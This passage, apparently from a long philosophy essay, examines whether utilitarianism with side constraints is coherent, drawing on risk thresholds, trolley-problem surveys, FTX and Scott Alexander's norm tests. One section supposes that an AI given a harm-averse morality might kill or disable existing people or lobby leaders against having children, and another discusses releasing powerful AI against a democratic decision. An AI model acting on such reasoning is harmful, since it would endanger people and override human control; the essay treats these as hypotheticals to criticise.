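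Rounding doesn't stop someone from splitting a large risk into small ones. A person who takes an independent 1% risk of killing the same victim 100 times has about a 63% chance of killing him. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once a person has already taken some risk. Someone who has taken one 0.6% risk might then round to the nearest 0.01. The expected weight of a second such risk, 0.006, would round up to 0.01, and she would have to avoid it.

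But someone has to decide which risks to add together. Suppose a bus driver has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on each trip and makes ten trips a day. If we add up the risks over his career, he will reach 1% after about 10,000 trips and have to stop driving after about four working years. If we count each act separately, a person can take a large risk by splitting it into small ones. It seems sensible to add up the risks within a single plan, but people can disagree about where one plan ends and another begins.

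Barrington also accepts a surprising result about uncertainty. Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber and knows that only one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line to fire, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, and not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, pulling the trigger will merely scare her, and not pulling it will do nothing.

Suppose a 1% risk of killing is just acceptable. Ronnie should then pull the trigger if enough lives depend on it. If he knew the bullet was in line, he should refuse, because he would be certain to kill Amber. If he knew it wasn't, he should also refuse, because he would be frightening her for nothing. So he should shoot if he doesn't look, even though he should refuse whatever he would learn by looking.

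Barrington replies that this isn't irrational for someone who doesn't judge acts by results alone. That answers the charge of irrationality, but it leaves Ronnie with a reason not to look. If 10,000 lives depend on the shot when the bullet is in line, shooting without looking prevents 100 expected deaths (0.01 × 10,000) and causes 0.01 expected killings. If he looks, he will save nobody. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible within her constraints may therefore prefer not to know the facts, which is an odd preference before a serious decision.

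### Is there a principled place to stop?

Even if constraints work in individual cases, *The train to crazy town* doubts that anyone can combine them with utilitarian reasoning in a principled way. It compares that reasoning to an express train because each troubling conclusion follows from the same starting point, which is weighing everyone's experiences against each other impartially. Someone who accepts one conclusion therefore has no principled reason to refuse the next.

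Cowen's argument keeps adding well-being to the worse of two options, and the same method can produce more of these conclusions. One is the "Very Repugnant Conclusion". Suppose World A contains 1,000 blissful people with 100 units of well-being each, for a total of 100,000. World B contains a million people in torment, at −100 units each, and 20 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.01 units each. The torment adds up to −100 million and the barely good lives to 200 million, so World B has the higher total, at 100 million.

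A person can believe that saving more lives is better without concluding that the surgeon should operate. That conclusion also requires believing that any means of saving them is permissible. If she thinks people have a right not to be used, she has a principled reason to reject this second belief.

Her view also avoids Cowen's formal result, which relies on the fact that if we keep adding the same positive real number, the total eventually passes any number we choose. Barrington's absolutist gives each act two scores and compares the second scores only if the first are equal. An act that violates no duty and saves 10 lives scores (0, 10). It beats an act that scores (−1, 10 billion), and would still do so however many more lives the other act saved.

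A moderate deontologist lets enough lives outweigh a constraint, but she may not object to killing one person to save a million. Risk is more of a problem for both of them, because it makes Cowen's recipe work again. Each of the bus driver's trips carries a risk small enough to ignore, but the combined risk is too large.

Constraints don't help much with World B, since choosing which world will exist need not involve killing or deceiving anybody. A commenter on the post suggests limiting how far small benefits add up. D'Alessandro notes that defenders of this "partial aggregation" often say enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death but no number of headaches can.

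This creates a problem. Suppose 1,000 cases of paralysis outweigh one death, 1,000 broken wrists outweigh one case of paralysis, 1,000 sprained fingers outweigh one broken wrist, and 1,000 headaches outweigh one sprained finger. A trillion headaches then seem to outweigh a death. To deny this, we have to reject one of the steps or say that each step is right but the conclusion doesn't follow.

Uncertainty about which moral theory is true doesn't easily block utilitarianism's unwelcome conclusions either. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism only a 1% chance of being right, and weighs each theory's verdict by its probability and by how much is at stake under that theory. A trillion possible future lives would still count as 10 billion. The post's argument is therefore a serious challenge to people who use "no funny business" to avoid unwelcome conclusions, but a weaker one to people who use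 it to rule out certain means.

### When a constraint against harm forbids too much

Someone might argue against World B that creating people who will live in torment is wrong because it harms them. But a general constraint against causing harm can forbid much more than creating such people.

Mogensen and MacAskill's "paralysis argument", as D'Alessandro presents it, combines two common deontological beliefs, that causing harm is worse than allowing it and that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. An ordinary drive delays other people by a few seconds. This changes when some couples conceive, and therefore which children they have. Those children and their descendants will suffer, enjoy themselves and affect other people for centuries.

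Suppose the driver causes 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 units of benefit in this way, and harms count ten times as much as benefits. Her drive then scores 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000. If she stays in bed, different people will suffer about as much, but she will only have allowed the harm, so she should apparently stay in bed. Mogensen and MacAskill raised this problem to get deontologists either to revise their views or to accept a much stronger concern for the long-run future, not to recommend staying in bed.

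D'Alessandro thinks Unruh gave the right reply. If an act doesn't, as judged in advance, increase anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The driver has no reason to think her trip raises any particular person's risk of harm, so the special constraint on doing harm doesn't apply.

This gives a sensible verdict about the drive, but it may permit too much elsewhere. The blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes a case from a paper by Kowalczyk. Three people are hidden in suitcases, one above a track and two on it. Pushing the upper suitcase off would kill the person inside and save the other two, but nobody knows who is where. If nobody pushes, each person has a 2/3 chance of dying. Pushing lowers this to 1/3, so all three would rationally vote for it.

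Unruh's principle seems to remove the special objection to pushing, because pushing raises nobody's risk. But if someone opened the suitcases first, pushing would raise one person's chance of death from 0 to 1, and most people would condemn it. As with Ronnie's revolver, a person who wants to save the most lives may do better by not looking inside.

Counting harms much more heavily than benefits can also imply that people shouldn't have children. Suppose a life will contain 80 units of good experiences and 20 of bad ones. If harms count ten times as much, creating that life scores 80 − 200 = −120. If they count only twice as much, it scores 80 − 40 = 40. But D'Alessandro points out that a theory becomes more like consequentialism as we bring the weights closer together.

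D'Alessandro worries about what a powerful AI system might do if its designers gave it a morality like this. Suppose the system aims to minimise its own future wrongs, and expects people to use it to help create 10²³ new lives. It might decide to kill or disable the roughly 10 billion people already alive. Even if it were forbidden to commit any wrong along the way, it could try to persuade humanity's leaders that nobody should have children.

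Barrington is more hopeful about constraints in AI systems, but recommends something narrower, such as an absolute ban on mass murder in a system that also has other goals. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, its designers have far more reason to suspect a fault than to trust the conclusion. One possible design has a component that looks for the most valuable act and another that vetoes unacceptable ones. The wording of the ban would still matter, because a system forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

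The two proposals are compatible. A person can rule out a few specific acts without believing that harms outweigh benefits, the belief that led to the strange conclusions about driving and children. So a short list of forbidden acts may be safer for someone with a utilitarian core than a general principle against causing harm.

### Must people stop each other?

Suppose a nurse learns that the surgeon is about to kill the young man, and she could stop him by calling the police. An agent-relative constraint gives the surgeon a reason not to kill, but it doesn't give the nurse a reason to call. If she says nothing, she kills nobody, and five people live instead of one. If she otherwise wants to do as much good as possible, it seems she should let him operate.

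Few people who condemn the surgeon would accept this. D'Alessandro quotes a related complaint from Chappell about deontologists who won't agree that it is better if fewer people kill innocents. Chappell thinks their refusal "seems like just another way of saying that the restrictions don't really matter".

The nurse would have a reason to call if the young man had a right to protection, but that right would settle the matter only if it outweighed the lives of the five patients. She could hold that it does and still deny that she may kill somebody to prevent other killings. Her rule would then be to protect people from killers, but only by permissible means. This rule is consistent, but it requires more than "do not kill", and she would need to say how much good she must give up to protect someone.

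Some deontologists think a constraint on killing doesn't cover acts that merely enable another person to kill. On one such view, a man whose family will otherwise die may drive terrorists to where they will kill a policeman, but he may not kill the policeman himself. So two people who both promise never to kill may disagree about whether to report a killer, and even about whether they may drive him to his victim.

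### Rewriting constraints as values

Philosophers sometimes try to "consequentialise" a constraint, which means finding a ranking of outcomes on which obeying the constraint always brings about the best one. The utilitarianism of rights is a simple attempt, but it fails because it tells the sheriff to hang an innocent man. To get the right verdicts, each person has to rank outcomes differently. Suppose the surgeon counts a killing that he commits now as badly as 1,000 ordinary deaths:

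| People he could save by killing the young man | Badness if he kills | Badness if he refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five patients with organ failure | 1,000 | 5 | Refuse |
| Five victims of other people's attempted murders | 1,000 | 5 | Refuse |
| Five people he poisoned last week | 1,000 | 5 | Refuse |
| A million people | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Kill |

The third verdict depends on the word "now". If the surgeon gave his past poisonings the same extra weight, refusing would score 5,000, so he should cut up the young man. The last row shows that this ranking has a threshold of 1,000 lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology cites Amartya Sen for the point that deontology with a sliding scale of thresholds may give exactly the same verdicts as a consequentialism that weights outcomes by who causes them.

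The result is no longer utilitarianism. Consequentialists generally think a good outcome gives everybody the same reason to bring it about. In the surgeon's ranking, his own killings count for far more than other people's, and everyone else has a different ranking. People who adopt this scheme still maximise something, but they no longer share one goal.

Absolute constraints are harder to rewrite as values to maximise. Ronnie should refuse to shoot if he knows that the bullet is in line, and also if he knows that it isn't. If we give each outcome a fixed value that makes refusing better in both situations, then refusing has a higher expected value whatever the probabilities are. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore also refuse when he doesn't know whether the bullet is in line. Barrington's absolutist shoots in that case, so Barrington concludes that such a person can't be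 represented as maximising expected value.

One could try to avoid this by treating "killing Amber after taking a 1% risk" and "killing Amber for certain" as different outcomes with different values. But finding such values proves very little, because we can find values to match almost any pattern of choices if we describe outcomes this finely.

For moderate views, consequentialising answers the charge of contradiction. If a person's verdicts match a single ranking of outcomes, she is as consistent as anyone who follows that ranking openly. But consistency doesn't determine which ranking she should choose. She could consistently count each killing she commits as 500 deaths or as 1,000, although the two weights give opposite answers when killing one person would save 990 others. A ranking that treats eating meat as a grave offence and fraud as a trivial one could be just as consistent.

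## Do people agree on what counts as funny business?

People could follow "utilitarianism, but no funny business" without spelling out what "funny business" means if they already agreed on which acts it rules out. Psychologists have studied how much people agree about such acts, but they have asked much more about killing than about lying or theft.

### Impartial concern without willingness to harm

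For years, psychologists measured how utilitarian people were by asking whether they would kill one person to save several. People who said yes tended to score higher on psychopathy, which is odd if the test measures a theory about caring for everyone equally. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued that these tests measured only half of utilitarianism. Utilitarians accept "instrumental harm", or harming some people to help more, but their central commitment is to "impartial beneficence", or promoting everyone's well-being without favouring oneself or one's family. Someone can accept this goal and still reject some ways of achieving it.

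The team built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two attitudes separately. Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan, reviewed 94 statements. The team cut these to 77, asked 960 people online how far they agreed with each, and looked for groups of statements to which each person tended to give similar answers. The final scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. Four concern instrumental harm, such as the claim that one may torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

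The two attitudes turned out to be almost unrelated. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.04 among the 960 people and 0.14 in a new sample of 282. The team divided the second sample at the midpoint of each half of the scale:

| | Low on instrumental harm | High on instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| High on impartial beneficence | 67 | 50 |
| Low on impartial beneficence | 118 | 47 |

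The 67 people in the top left, 24% of the sample, appear to believe in "utilitarianism, but no funny business". The combination seems psychologically natural, since people with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. But most of the 67 probably endorsed impartial beneficence only mildly, given that only 16% of the whole sample averaged 5 or more on it.

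The scale would also misplace many people who hold the stance. One of the five statements about impartial beneficence is that failing to help someone is "just as wrong" as actively harming them, which people who refuse to kill one person to save five often deny. Two others would require people to give up a kidney or a leg. A woman who donates half her income and thinks everyone's well-being matters equally might answer 6 to the statements about money and equal concern, 3 to those about the kidney and the leg, and 1 to the one about failing to help. Her average would be 3.8, just below the midpoint of 4, so if she also rejected instrumental harm, she would fall among the 118 people the team labelled "deontologists".

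A low score on instrumental harm is ambiguous too. A utilitarian who trusts nobody to judge when torture would do more good than harm could give the same answers as someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever the results.

None of the nine statements mentions lying, theft or promises. The team tested five statements about lying and promise-keeping but dropped them, partly because few people of any moral outlook think lying is always wrong. Dropping them makes sense in a test of utilitarianism, but the answers would have been especially useful for finding out what people count as funny business. Answers about killing are a poor substitute, because Kahane and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several were no more likely than others to approve of lying for the greater good.

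### Do philosophers and later samples show the same split?

Kahane and colleagues also gave the scale to 81 people who worked on or studied moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. In this group, scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75. Those who accepted impartial beneficence usually accepted instrumental harm as well.

One explanation for the correlation is that people who think hard about impartial beneficence come to see constraints as unjustified. But the team deliberately recruited from both utilitarian-leaning and anti-utilitarian institutes, which would produce a high correlation even if studying philosophy changed nobody's mind. The correlation was also about as high among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78). One might expect a larger difference if years of reflection strengthened the link between the two attitudes.

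The split among non-philosophers has held up fairly well. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, surveyed 378 mostly young Germans and again found a correlation of 0.04. They had to adjust the statistical model to allow for extra overlap between some statements, such as those about the kidney and the leg. Most but not all other translations have also produced two separate groups of statements.

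A Chinese sample may be an exception. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) reports the reliability of each half of the scale and of the whole, meaning how consistently people answer the statements in it. Combining two unrelated sets of statements should lower the reliability. This happened in Germany, where the halves had reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.72 and the whole scale had 0.67. In the Chinese sample, the halves had 0.79 and 0.86 but the whole had 0.89, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the halves.

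Even so, the Chinese participants may not have connected the two ideas as philosophers do. Agreeing with any of the nine statements raises a person's score, so the figures could also arise if some of them tended to agree with everything and others with nothing.

### Killing one to save five in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website about moral dilemmas. Each visitor considered three versions of the trolley problem: an ordinary side track, a side track that loops back to the main one, and a footbridge from which the bystander has to push a large man in front of the trolley.

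Averaged across countries, 81% of people endorsed killing the one in the side-track case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) reports broadly consistent results from a similar study of 45 countries.

The shared order suggests that people everywhere respond to some of the same features of these cases, but it doesn't give them a shared rule. Suppose that everyone who accepts a killing in one case also accepts it in the cases that more people approve of. The averages would then divide people into four groups, each of which could be following a different rule:

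| Cases in which a person accepts the killing | Share of people | A rule that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | Save the greater number |
| Side track and loop | 21% | Never kill by physically attacking someone |
| Side track only | 9% | Never use a person's death to save others |
| None | 19% | Never kill |

Real answers are surely messier than this, and each pattern of answers is also consistent with other rules. Someone who would push the man may still refuse to cut up the surgeon's patient. But all four groups could rank the three cases the same way by acceptability and still disagree about whether to act in at least one.

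Acceptance of killing also varied by country. It was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for the side track and 0.64 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that might make them seem untrustworthy. If so, some of the variation may come from what people are willing to say or even consider, rather than from different conclusions about the same arguments.

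The percentages themselves are not a reliable guide to what most people think. The participants chose to visit the website, and the team estimates that a third were young, college-educated men. Results can also differ widely between studies, even for the best-known case in the field. In an American experiment published in 2018, only 31% endorsed pushing the man.

### Whom do people trust?

The American experiment comes from *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018), a paper on what people think of someone who reasons like a utilitarian. In one study, 953 participants read about another person's judgment in a moral dilemma. Some dilemmas were about whether to kill one person to save many. Others were about whether a woman should help a relative or a larger number of strangers, for example by giving $500 to her grandson for car repairs or to a charity that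 provides polio vaccines.

Participants rated people who approved of killing as much less moral than people who refused (4.37 versus 5.55 out of 7), a difference of about one standard deviation (d = 1.04). Participants could also send the person up to 30 cents. The researchers doubled the amount sent, and the person could then return some of the money. Participants sent an average of 17 cents to people who approved of killing and 20 cents to people who refused. This difference was small (d = 0.23) and came from a dilemma about testing vaccines on lab assistants, not from the footbridge case.

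By contrast, participants rated people who favoured the strangers almost exactly as moral as those who favoured the relative (5.04 and 5.10), and sent both groups the same amount of money. But they thought those who favoured the strangers would make worse friends and spouses, by about half a standard deviation, and slightly better political leaders.

People therefore seem to see neglecting a relative as a fault in a friend, but not as immoral in general. This makes it hard to say whether "no funny business" protects families. Econlib's post on Dan Moller describes a hypothetical parent who steals from their own child to promote the overall good. Moller thinks most people don't even regard this as an ideal they fall short of. The grandmother in the experiment disappoints her grandson but takes nothing that belongs to him, so people who would all condemn the thieving parent may still disagree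 about her.

Everett, Colombatto, Crockett and colleagues tested similar attitudes towards leaders during the Covid-19 pandemic in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021). Their final sample was 23,929 people in 22 countries. Participants read a leader's argument on one of five issues and rated how much they trusted the leader. The researchers treated three issues as cases of instrumental harm: whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, whether to consider ending a lockdown and whether to make contact tracing compulsory. The other two concerned whether a country should send medicine or protective equipment wherever it was needed most or keep it for its own citizens.

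| Issue | Trust in leader who argued for the utilitarian option (1 to 7) | Trust in leader who argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 |

When participants chose which leader should control a charitable donation, the estimated chance of picking the utilitarian was 21% after an argument about instrumental harm and 50% after one about impartial beneficence. The evidence from these votes is weaker, because a second analysis planned in advance did not meet its stricter threshold for statistical significance.

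People seem to want leaders who care about everyone but won't sacrifice anyone, which is close to what the phrase describes. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) reports exceptions. The pandemic study also used a very broad idea of harm. A government that requires people to carry tracing devices doesn't lie to, rob or kill them. If compulsory tracing counts as funny business because it invades privacy, the phrase may also rule out many ordinary public health measures.

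### Can a survey show whether the view is coherent?

Surveys compare the views of different people, whereas coherence depends on how the parts of one view fit together. Two people who disagree about the footbridge may each have a consistent and complete set of principles, and even if everyone agreed about it, they could all be relying on an unexplained list.

A researcher could study coherence more directly by giving each person many cases, looking for contradictions and asking what rule the person had in mind. Kahane and colleagues mention that people who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract don't tend to reject the deontological principles that conflict with them. Many people would therefore say yes both to "always do what produces the most well-being" and to "never kill an innocent person". They might be able to reconcile the two if somebody pointed out the conflict, but the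 result suggests that many have not yet had to.

People's answers may also depend on their recent experience. In one experiment in the 2025 paper *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, some participants learned that weighing costs and benefits led to good outcomes, and others learned that following moral rules did. The first group later scored higher on the instrumental harm part of the Oxford scale, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.56). A prudent utilitarian would welcome this as a sensible response to evidence about which method works, but someone who believes in an absolute constraint would be alarmed that a few lucky results could weaken people's objections to torture.

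Surveys matter more if a defender of the phrase says that "funny business" means whatever ordinary people would recognise as such. That is a claim about what people think, so evidence can count against it. The studies give this defender some support, since people in very different countries find it worse to push a man to his death than to divert a trolley towards him. But the defender also needs to know whether pushing him is forbidden, and common opinion doesn't settle that if half of a country would push him and half would not.

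### After FTX, agreement on the verdict but not the reason

Effective altruists who discussed the collapse of FTX largely agreed that taking customers' money was wrong, but agreed much less about why it was wrong or what would stop it from happening again.

William MacAskill wrote that if FTX had misused customers' money, effective altruism's aim of improving the world in no way justified the fraud. He said clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and that anyone who thinks they are the exception is fooling themselves. The objection to ends justifying means sounds like a constraint, which would hold even for someone who had calculated correctly. The warning about exceptions sounds more like Hare's reason for distrusting our own calculations. Both rule out a fraud by someone who has overestimated the benefits, so MacAskill didn't have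 to choose between them to condemn this one.

Others, including Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's largest donors, concluded that effective altruism needed to become more deontological. An effective altruist with a background in ethics replied that this was the wrong lesson, because people can talk themselves out of constraints too. The writer wanted people to study how powerful people make decisions and perhaps to reform institutions. On this view, the movement should care more about whether anyone can check what a billionaire does with his money than about whether he sincerely believes in honesty.

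The two proposals are compatible, since a firm can have both an honest director and an independent auditor. But they differ on what went wrong. If the restriction is a rule for individuals, Bankman-Fried broke it when he misused the money. If it also covers how people acquire and hold power, running a huge exchange with almost no internal controls might have been funny business even if no customer had lost money.

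Effective altruists also argued about whether two closely linked financial firms should have to disclose that their chief executives are dating. One person thought auditors should assume any two firms will collude if they can profit from it, and leave people's private lives alone. Someone who worked in financial risk management answered that romantic partners take risks for each other that business partners would not. They disagreed about whether keeping a relationship private can itself be misconduct, though neither defended fraud.

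Even the ban on killing was less firm than it looked. One commenter warned strongly against people who appoint themselves to make hard choices for everyone else, but would still kill a president who was about to start a nuclear war. The "constraint consequentialists" described in Astral Codex Ten would not assassinate an elected leader whose policies will kill thousands. They might make an exception to prevent billions of deaths, or to stop a leader who is about to launch the missiles. If so, they agree with the commenter, but we can't tell from their promise not to assassinate anyone.

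### Scott Alexander's two lists

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that people who accuse utilitarians of funny business overlook their own. In *Less Utilitarian Than Thou*, he argues that people break ordinary moral rules for a supposed greater good in cases such as compulsory schooling, the public shaming of people with the wrong opinions, and officials bending the truth to prevent a panic. Compulsory schooling, he says, separates children from their families and confines them in a place they may not leave, and shaming people breaks the rule against bullying.

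A second list contains positions that get him called a utilitarian. He wants to let people choose embryos without genetic diseases, cut drug regulations that kill more people than they save, and spend more on preventing disasters that could kill billions. He also supports people who earn a lot of money legally and ethically and then donate it. He understands why some of this makes people uneasy, since earning money ethically might lead to earning it unethically. But he thinks the items on the first list are much worse because they already break clear rules.

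Few parents would accept his description of schooling. They would say that a school is not a prison, and that adults may make children do things for the children's own good. This reply doesn't depend on a greater good for society, so parents may not be making the trade he attributes to them. Many people accept the rule "never imprison the innocent" but disagree about whether it covers a classroom, so their verdict on schooling depends heavily on how they describe it.

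Alexander anticipates the objection that every policy sacrifices something. Gun control limits the right to bear arms to save lives, and opponents of gun control accept some deaths to protect that right. He leaves this case off his list because he thinks nobody had established that the right to bear arms was sacred and that preventing deaths wasn't. Many Americans would answer that their constitution did establish this. He has to decide which rules are sacred before he can decide which cases belong on the list, and much of what people disagree about is which rules are sacred.

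He attributes the double standard to people's dislike of mixing sacred things, like human lives, with arithmetic. They look for a respectable reason for their discomfort and settle on "doing evil for the greater good". Manipulating a political story involves no arithmetic and feels normal, so they let it pass. He also considers whether people allow governments to make trades that individuals may not, but rejects this because many people approve of individuals who shame others, and would be horrified by a government that adopted eugenics on the basis of a calculation.

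Results from Everett and colleagues count against a simple version of this explanation. In another of their studies, 192 participants rated a woman who chose to help strangers because it would bring more happiness to more people as much more "strategic" than one who helped her family (d = 0.91), but as equally moral (d = 0.02). A cool weighing of benefits doesn't seem to repel people much when nobody gets hurt. But the women in these stories didn't put a number on anyone's life, as an economist who sets a price for kidneys might, so Alexander could still be right about the policies on his second list.

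### When the conclusion itself is the objection

Alexander judges an act by the rules it breaks. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) instead criticises utilitarianism mainly for the future it recommends. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems could become conscious and might get far more pleasure than humans from the same resources. If a unit of electricity gives a human 1 unit of well-being and an AI 1,000, a utilitarian who wants the highest total would give all the electricity to the AI, even if humans died out as a result.

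The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. AI Frontiers objects that this leaves humanity in a "terrarium" and shows whom utilitarians would choose if they could not provide for both. A defender could reply that the terrarium might be large, since 0.01% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is 10 million stars, far more than humanity has now. But that reply doesn't address whom utilitarians would choose.

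Bans on lying, stealing and killing don't fully meet this objection. If people freely chose to have fewer children and leave their property to machines, AI could replace humanity without anybody breaking those rules. Someone who uses "no funny business" only to rule out certain methods might see nothing wrong with that. Someone who finds it appalling needs to add that humanity should survive, or that humans may favour their own kind, and either addition changes the goal of utilitarianism.

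The essay does describe one plan that most completions would forbid. If voters decided to keep humans in charge, some utilitarians might release powerful AI systems anyway, expecting them to create a better world. Doing so would override a democratic decision and risk everyone's lives. A person with a constraint against gambling with other people's lives could refuse, however many happy AIs were at stake. AI Frontiers concedes that the influential people it discusses may not endorse human extinction, but predicts that some utilitarians would accept the risk. It offers less evidence for this prediction than for its claims about what utilitarianism implies. Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, thinks roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect machines to be morally better than us. This is one person's estimate, and people can hold that view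 without being utilitarians.

AI Frontiers prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights each individual's well-being by how closely they are connected to the person deciding. This would let parents put their children first, but it doesn't ban funny business. Suppose a man gives his daughter's well-being ten times the weight of a stranger's. If he steals something worth 5 units of well-being to the stranger and gives it to his daughter, who gains only 1 unit from it, the theft scores (10 × 1) − 5 = +5. Under Eigenism, he should therefore steal it unless he adds a rule against theft.

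The weights don't necessarily protect humanity either. If he gives each AI a ten-thousandth of the weight of a human, 100 trillion equally happy AIs still count for as much as 10 billion people. To avoid the conclusion described as troubling in AI Frontiers, he would have to ignore the AIs altogether or cap their total weight.

People can react to animals in the same way. If a shrimp's suffering matters a thousandth as much as a human's, helping a million shrimp is as good as giving the same help to 1,000 people. A donor who acts on this hurts nobody, but many people would think that the reasoning had gone wrong. They may doubt that shrimp feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, emphasise that we don't know what consciousness is, which beings have it or how to test for it. But some people would refuse to put shrimp before humans even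 if they were sure that shrimp suffer, and no scientific discovery would settle their disagreement with the donor.

Two people can both support preventing existential risks and still mean different things by the phrase. Alexander puts this work on his list of harmless policies because such disasters could kill billions of people. The AI Frontiers essay questions some of the thinking behind it. According to the essay, Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life that originates on Earth from risks to humans. If humans died out and happy AIs flourished, that would be a disaster for humans but hardly one for Earth-originating intelligent life. A donor who wants to protect humans and one who wants to protect intelligent life might fund the same research on preventing pandemics. But they would disagree about a plan that made intelligent life more likely to survive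 and humans less likely to, even if the plan required no lying, stealing or killing.

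## What happened when two camps applied the same restriction to AI companies?

In spring 2026, Scott Alexander described a dispute between two groups who want to prevent an AI catastrophe and agree that some ways of doing so are off limits. According to *What Deontological Bars?*, each group is nervous that the other is crossing a deontological bar. They aren't arguing about whether AIs should replace humans, which is the question in *Suicidal Compassion*.

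One camp wants to help the least irresponsible AI companies build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, before their more reckless competitors do. The other wants to pause or ban the research. People can pursue both plans at once, and the camps disagree partly about which is more likely to work.

Some people in the second camp suspect that it is wrong to support any company racing to build something that could end the world. If one company's product has a 90% chance of doing so and another's has an 80% chance, helping the second still looks to them like endorsing evil. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off, but taking the job still seems wrong.

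Some people in the first camp have a similar worry about mass campaigning. To win elections, a pause movement might have to work with politicians as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, welcome people who just don't want a data centre near their homes, and chant empty slogans outside company offices. It also can't fully control who joins, and violent people may try to join.

The usual list of lying, stealing and killing doesn't include taking a job or holding a rally. To decide whether either counts as funny business, the two camps need a rule that covers cases they didn't have in mind when they agreed to the restriction.

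### Alexander's three tests

Alexander starts with the ban on assassinating elected leaders and gives two reasons for it. The first, a prudent utilitarian's reason, is that the assassin is probably wrong about the results. The second is that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, so even if this assassin is one, the only stable arrangement is for everyone who thinks so to hold back. This second reason depends on what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and Alexander looks for a general rule that captures it.

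His first test is to act as if one's maxim, the principle behind the act, would become a general law. This forbids assassination, but it has the same problem as Parfit's pacifist rule, because it seems to require Ukraine to disarm, which would be disastrous if Ukraine did it alone.

Alexander's second test is whether you would be the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine can keep its army because other countries have armies too. Assassination stays forbidden because it is rare and the authorities usually punish it. It can be hard to decide when a norm has stopped working. After several attempts on President Trump's life, Alexander still doesn't think Republicans would be allowed to retaliate in kind, but he expects that some paranoid person would disagree.

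The second test would also let him exaggerate the benefits of a very effective charity on his blog to attract donations, which he thinks is wrong. There is clearly no working norm against mild online misinformation, so he wouldn't be the first to break one.

The third test forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down and an enemy is taking advantage of those who keep it. This exception lets Ukraine keep its army, but it doesn't let Alexander exaggerate, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at him and he doesn't automatically lose by staying honest.

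| Act | General law | Don't break a working norm first | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassinating an elected leader | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Keeping Ukraine's army | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Exaggerating a charity's benefits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Supporting the least irresponsible AI company | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Running a mass political campaign | Depends on its methods | Permits | Permits, with doubts |
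| Becoming a slightly less brutal camp guard | Forbids | Permits | May permit |

Alexander uses the third test to clear both camps. AI companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so any norm against supporting them has thoroughly broken down. He also sees no rival group holding back that the first camp would betray by going ahead. The norm against mass politics, he thinks, has broken down even further. But he is uneasy about clearing the second camp on these grounds, because a pause movement as unscrupulous as the worst existing movements would break no norm and still seem bad. He wonders whether the movement should be no worse than average, or no worse than its direct opponents, but doesn't choose.

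The camp guard is the most awkward case. The camp already has guards, so the norm against working there has broken down too, and Alexander notices that his argument for supporting AI companies would excuse taking the job. He thinks refusing it requires a person to act as if everyone else would also refuse, while knowing that they won't. But the same commitment would require Ukraine to disarm.

Separating the cases by who loses when a person keeps the norm doesn't help the first camp much. Ukraine loses if it disarms, while a guard who turns down the job loses nothing to the other guards, although the prisoners suffer more. But a safety researcher who turns down a job at an AI company doesn't personally lose the race either. If "losing" includes harm to the people she wants to protect, the exception covers the guard as well. If it doesn't, the exception may cover a company with reckless competitors,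 but it is hard to see how it covers the people who work there.

### How much losing is enough?

Alexander asks what he should do if rival bloggers' misinformation loses him 10% of his subscriptions, or loses the causes he supports 10% of their votes or donations. He thinks he would have to accept the loss and stay honest. But he can't say how large a loss would justify exaggerating, and he doubts that exaggerating would suddenly become permissible at any threshold.

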